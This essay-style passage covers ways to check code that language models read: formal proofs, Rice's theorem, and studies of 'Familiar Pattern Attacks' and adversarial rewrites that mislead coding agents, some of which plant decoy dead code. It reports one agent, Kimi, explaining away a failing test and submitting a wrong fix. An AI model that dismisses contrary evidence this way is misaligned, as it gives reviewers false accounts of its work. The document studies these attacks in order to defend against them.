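For a non-empty list of n items, let m = n − 1 be the number of items before the last one. The inner loop runs over `range(n-i-2)`, and n − i − 2 equals m − i − 1, which is the bound the usual bubble sort would have for a list of m items. The outer loop makes one extra pass, but the inner loop is empty on that pass. The altered function therefore sorts the first m items exactly as the usual bubble sort would and leaves the last item in place. The result is in order if and only if the last item is at least as large as all the others.

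For real programs, someone first writes the desired property in a formal language. They usually also have to give the tool hints, such as a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats a loop. For the usual bubble sort, one such invariant is that after each pass, one more of the largest items is in its final place at the end. The altered function can break this on its first pass because it never moves the last item.

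If the tool finds a proof, the property holds for every input, provided that the tool's assumptions about the programming language and its libraries are correct. If it doesn't, the program may be wrong, the hints may be poor, or the tool may not be powerful enough. A good tool will also look for a specific input that breaks the property, which would show that the program is wrong.

A reviewer can use the same methods to prove that two programs are equivalent, which is stronger than differential testing because it covers inputs that nobody tried. This would be useful after a meaning-preserving rewrite, when the older version is trusted. But if the older version has a security flaw, an equivalent rewrite has it too, and the proof would not reveal it.

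The most common weakness in a formal proof is probably the property being proved. For example, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the property "the returned list is in order", so a property for sorting must also require the result to contain the same items as the input. Even then, the function could send a copy of the list to a third party without violating the property.

### Rice's theorem

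The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no tool can answer a question such as "Does this function sort every list?" correctly and in finite time for every program. His theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It does not cover properties of the program's text. For example, a tool can easily determine whether a program contains the word `print`, but no tool can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints anything.

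To prove this for sorting, suppose the tool existed. Take any program Q and write a new function that first runs Q, ignores its result, and then sorts a list correctly. The new function sorts every list if Q eventually finishes, and never sorts anything if Q runs forever. Running the tool on the new function would therefore reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the tool can't exist.

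The theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but we can still prove things about a particular program, as the bubble sort shows. Every checker has to reject some programs, run forever on some, raise false alarms or miss faults. A language model is also an algorithm, so longer reasoning can't remove the limit.

When a tool fails, the most useful result for a reviewer is "unknown". A symbolic tool that runs out of time can list the paths it didn't explore, and the reviewer can examine those or reject the code. A model that has misread a familiar function usually gives a normal-looking answer, so the reviewer has little reason to check it.

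### Coding agents that could have run the code

Coding agents are language models connected to tools, so they can search a project, edit files and run commands. They can therefore check their own reading of a program. Bernstein and colleagues tested Familiar Pattern Attacks on two of them, Cursor and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5, using 50 of the most popular repositories on GitHub. The attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time.

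When Gao and colleagues tested how well GPT-5 predicted the output of programs, clutter and false comments had almost no effect. These mislead in a different way from altered patterns.

The 97% is hard to interpret because it is the highest success rate, and the slides give no average, no separate rate for each agent and no number of trials. It can't be the share of the 50 repositories with one trial each, because 48 successes would be 96% and 49 would be 98%. It must come from repeated trials, a subset of the repositories or some other count. The result shows that access to execution didn't reliably protect these agents, but we can't infer from it how often a typical attack would work.

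Bernstein and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, saying that the agents did not run the code because they recognised the familiar pattern and felt no need to check it. This is plausible and matches the failures of models that had no tools. But the slides don't report how often the agents ran any code, or compare them with agents that were required to. If agents stopped making the mistake once they had to run the relevant function, overconfidence would be the likely cause.

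An agent can also go wrong even if it runs the code. A Familiar Pattern Attack leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so the project's tests still pass. An agent that ran them would see nothing unusual and might become more confident in its mistaken account. The run has to test what the agent believes about the program. For example, if the agent believes that a certain branch sanitizes user input, it needs a log showing whether that branch ran.

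### Agents on rewritten projects

Mahmud and colleagues' main experiment, published in August 2026, measured how agents handle meaning-preserving rewrites when they can search a project and run its tests. They used 54 bug-fixing tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from the newer SWE-bench Pro. The four models were Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each attempted the tasks through two scaffolds (programs that connect a model to its tools), OpenCode and the simpler mini-SWE agent.

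Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single failure after a rewrite is weak evidence that the rewrite caused it. Each combination of model and scaffold therefore attempted every original task 20 times, then attempted 20 randomly rewritten versions of each task once, for a total of 17,280 attempts. The rewrites affected about 7% of the lines in a typical project and included swapped branches, renamed variables and dead code. Some of the dead code contained words from the bug report so that it would appear in the agent's searches.

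| Tasks and scaffold | Solved originally | Average drop after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE agent | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, mini-SWE agent | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

These drops are small. The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and six of the falls were statistically significant. If the rewrites had no effect, we would expect fewer than one significant fall by chance, so they almost certainly had a real effect in at least one combination. The largest fall was 6.7 points, for Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it.

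No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent but 5.5 with OpenCode, while MiniMax lost 2.7 with mini-SWE agent and 0.5 with OpenCode. A company choosing a model therefore can't assume it will be as robust in one scaffold as in another.

The rewrites also made solved tasks more expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost rose in all eight combinations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly at all with mini-SWE agent. The number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%, so much of the extra cost came from the agents reading and writing more at each step.

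The study can't show that the drops were small because agents could run the code, since it had no group of agents that were unable to. Ordinary models that could only read code lost 14 points when Lam and colleagues cluttered it, but those models were older and had a different task. Mahmud and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds because their rewrites were random, and an adversary who watched the agent and kept the most damaging rewrites could do more harm. They also limited the number of misleading search results, after finding that agents often noticed when there were too many and restored the original project.

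They also read through 20 of the attempts, and one shows how running code can fail to help. Kimi was fixing a bug in pytest, a popular testing tool, and one of the project's tests failed. A rewrite had split a log message in the code into two pieces of text, without changing the code's behaviour. Kimi blamed the split message rather than its own change and submitted an incorrect fix. The failed test was accurate evidence, but Kimi explained it away, much as reasoning models explained away altered conditions in puzzles.

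### Requiring execution or leaving it to the agent

An agent that decides for itself when to run code will presumably do so when it is unsure. This saves time on ordinary work, but an altered pattern works by making the model confident. Suppose an agent runs 90% of the functions it finds unclear and 5% of those that look familiar. Altered patterns look familiar, so 95% of them go unchecked, however often the agent runs code overall.

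Telling the agent to run code whenever it has doubts would not fix this. A rule based on who wrote the code and what the code can affect would be safer, because it doesn't rely on how the model reads the code. Bernstein and colleagues recommend dynamic analysis for critical tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and sorting malware, and for highly untrusted code. They think using it everywhere would be too slow and expensive, and it isn't always possible.

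A stronger objection, from Bernstein and colleagues, is that if every conclusion needs a run or a symbolic check, the system becomes a conventional program analyser, with all the drawbacks that people hoped to avoid by using a language model. This is a good argument against checking everything, but selective checking can take much less machine time. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 changes a day and each sandboxed run takes ten minutes. Running them all takes about 167 hours of machine time a day. Running only the 5% that come from outsiders or affect sensitive code takes about eight.

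If the model chooses that 5% by reading each change and deciding whether it is sensitive, an attacker can try to mislead that decision too. The author's account and the list of files changed are harder to disguise, although an attacker may take over a trusted account. Checking a random sample of the remaining changes would reduce this risk. With a 5% sample, someone who submitted 20 deceptive changes would have a 64% chance of having at least one of them checked.

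A requirement to "run the code" is also too vague, since the agent could satisfy it with tests that don't check the disputed branch. A better rule would require the agent to write down what a function returns or which branch runs before seeing the result. The sandbox would then run the code, and an ordinary program would compare the prediction with the result. The agent would have no chance to explain away a mismatch, as Kimi did with the failed test. If the code won't run, the report should describe the claim as unchecked, so that a reviewer can decide whether to accept untrusted code based only on a model's claim.

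### Dividing the work between a model and an analyser

Much of the cost of these checks is the work of preparing them. Somebody has to write test inputs, build stand-ins for missing parts and state the properties to prove. A language model can do a lot of this, and its mistakes are more dangerous in some of these jobs than in others:

| The model's job | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Suggesting test inputs | The tests may miss a fault |
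| Suggesting a loop invariant | The proof fails and the tool wastes time |
| Stating the property to prove | The tool may prove something irrelevant |
| Describing outside code that the tool can't read | The tool may approve a faulty program |
| Deciding which warnings to dismiss | The user may never see a real fault |

A bad invariant is fairly harmless because the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. In the last three jobs, nothing checks the model's contribution, so abstraction bias can return. For instance, a symbolic tool might correctly warn that the altered bubble sort leaves some lists unsorted, but a model asked to filter out false alarms might discard the warning because bubble sort is known to work.

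The model's recognition of familiar code can help here because it gives a tool a claim to test. If the model identifies the altered function as a sort, the tool can compare the function with `sorted` on random lists, find that `[1, 3, 2]` comes back unchanged, and report the difference. The user needs to see the tool's finding itself, not only the model's summary. The tool should also use a fixed rule to choose which functions to check. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the check by getting the model to overlook the function.

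To measure what such a combination adds, testers would need to run the model alone, the analyser alone and the two together on the same altered patterns, with unaltered versions as a control. They would also need to record how many programs the analyser couldn't handle and how long it took. Even if the combined system caught every altered pattern in short, self-contained functions, the analyser might still return "unknown" for most of a large project, and the reviewer would then be relying on the model alone for that code.
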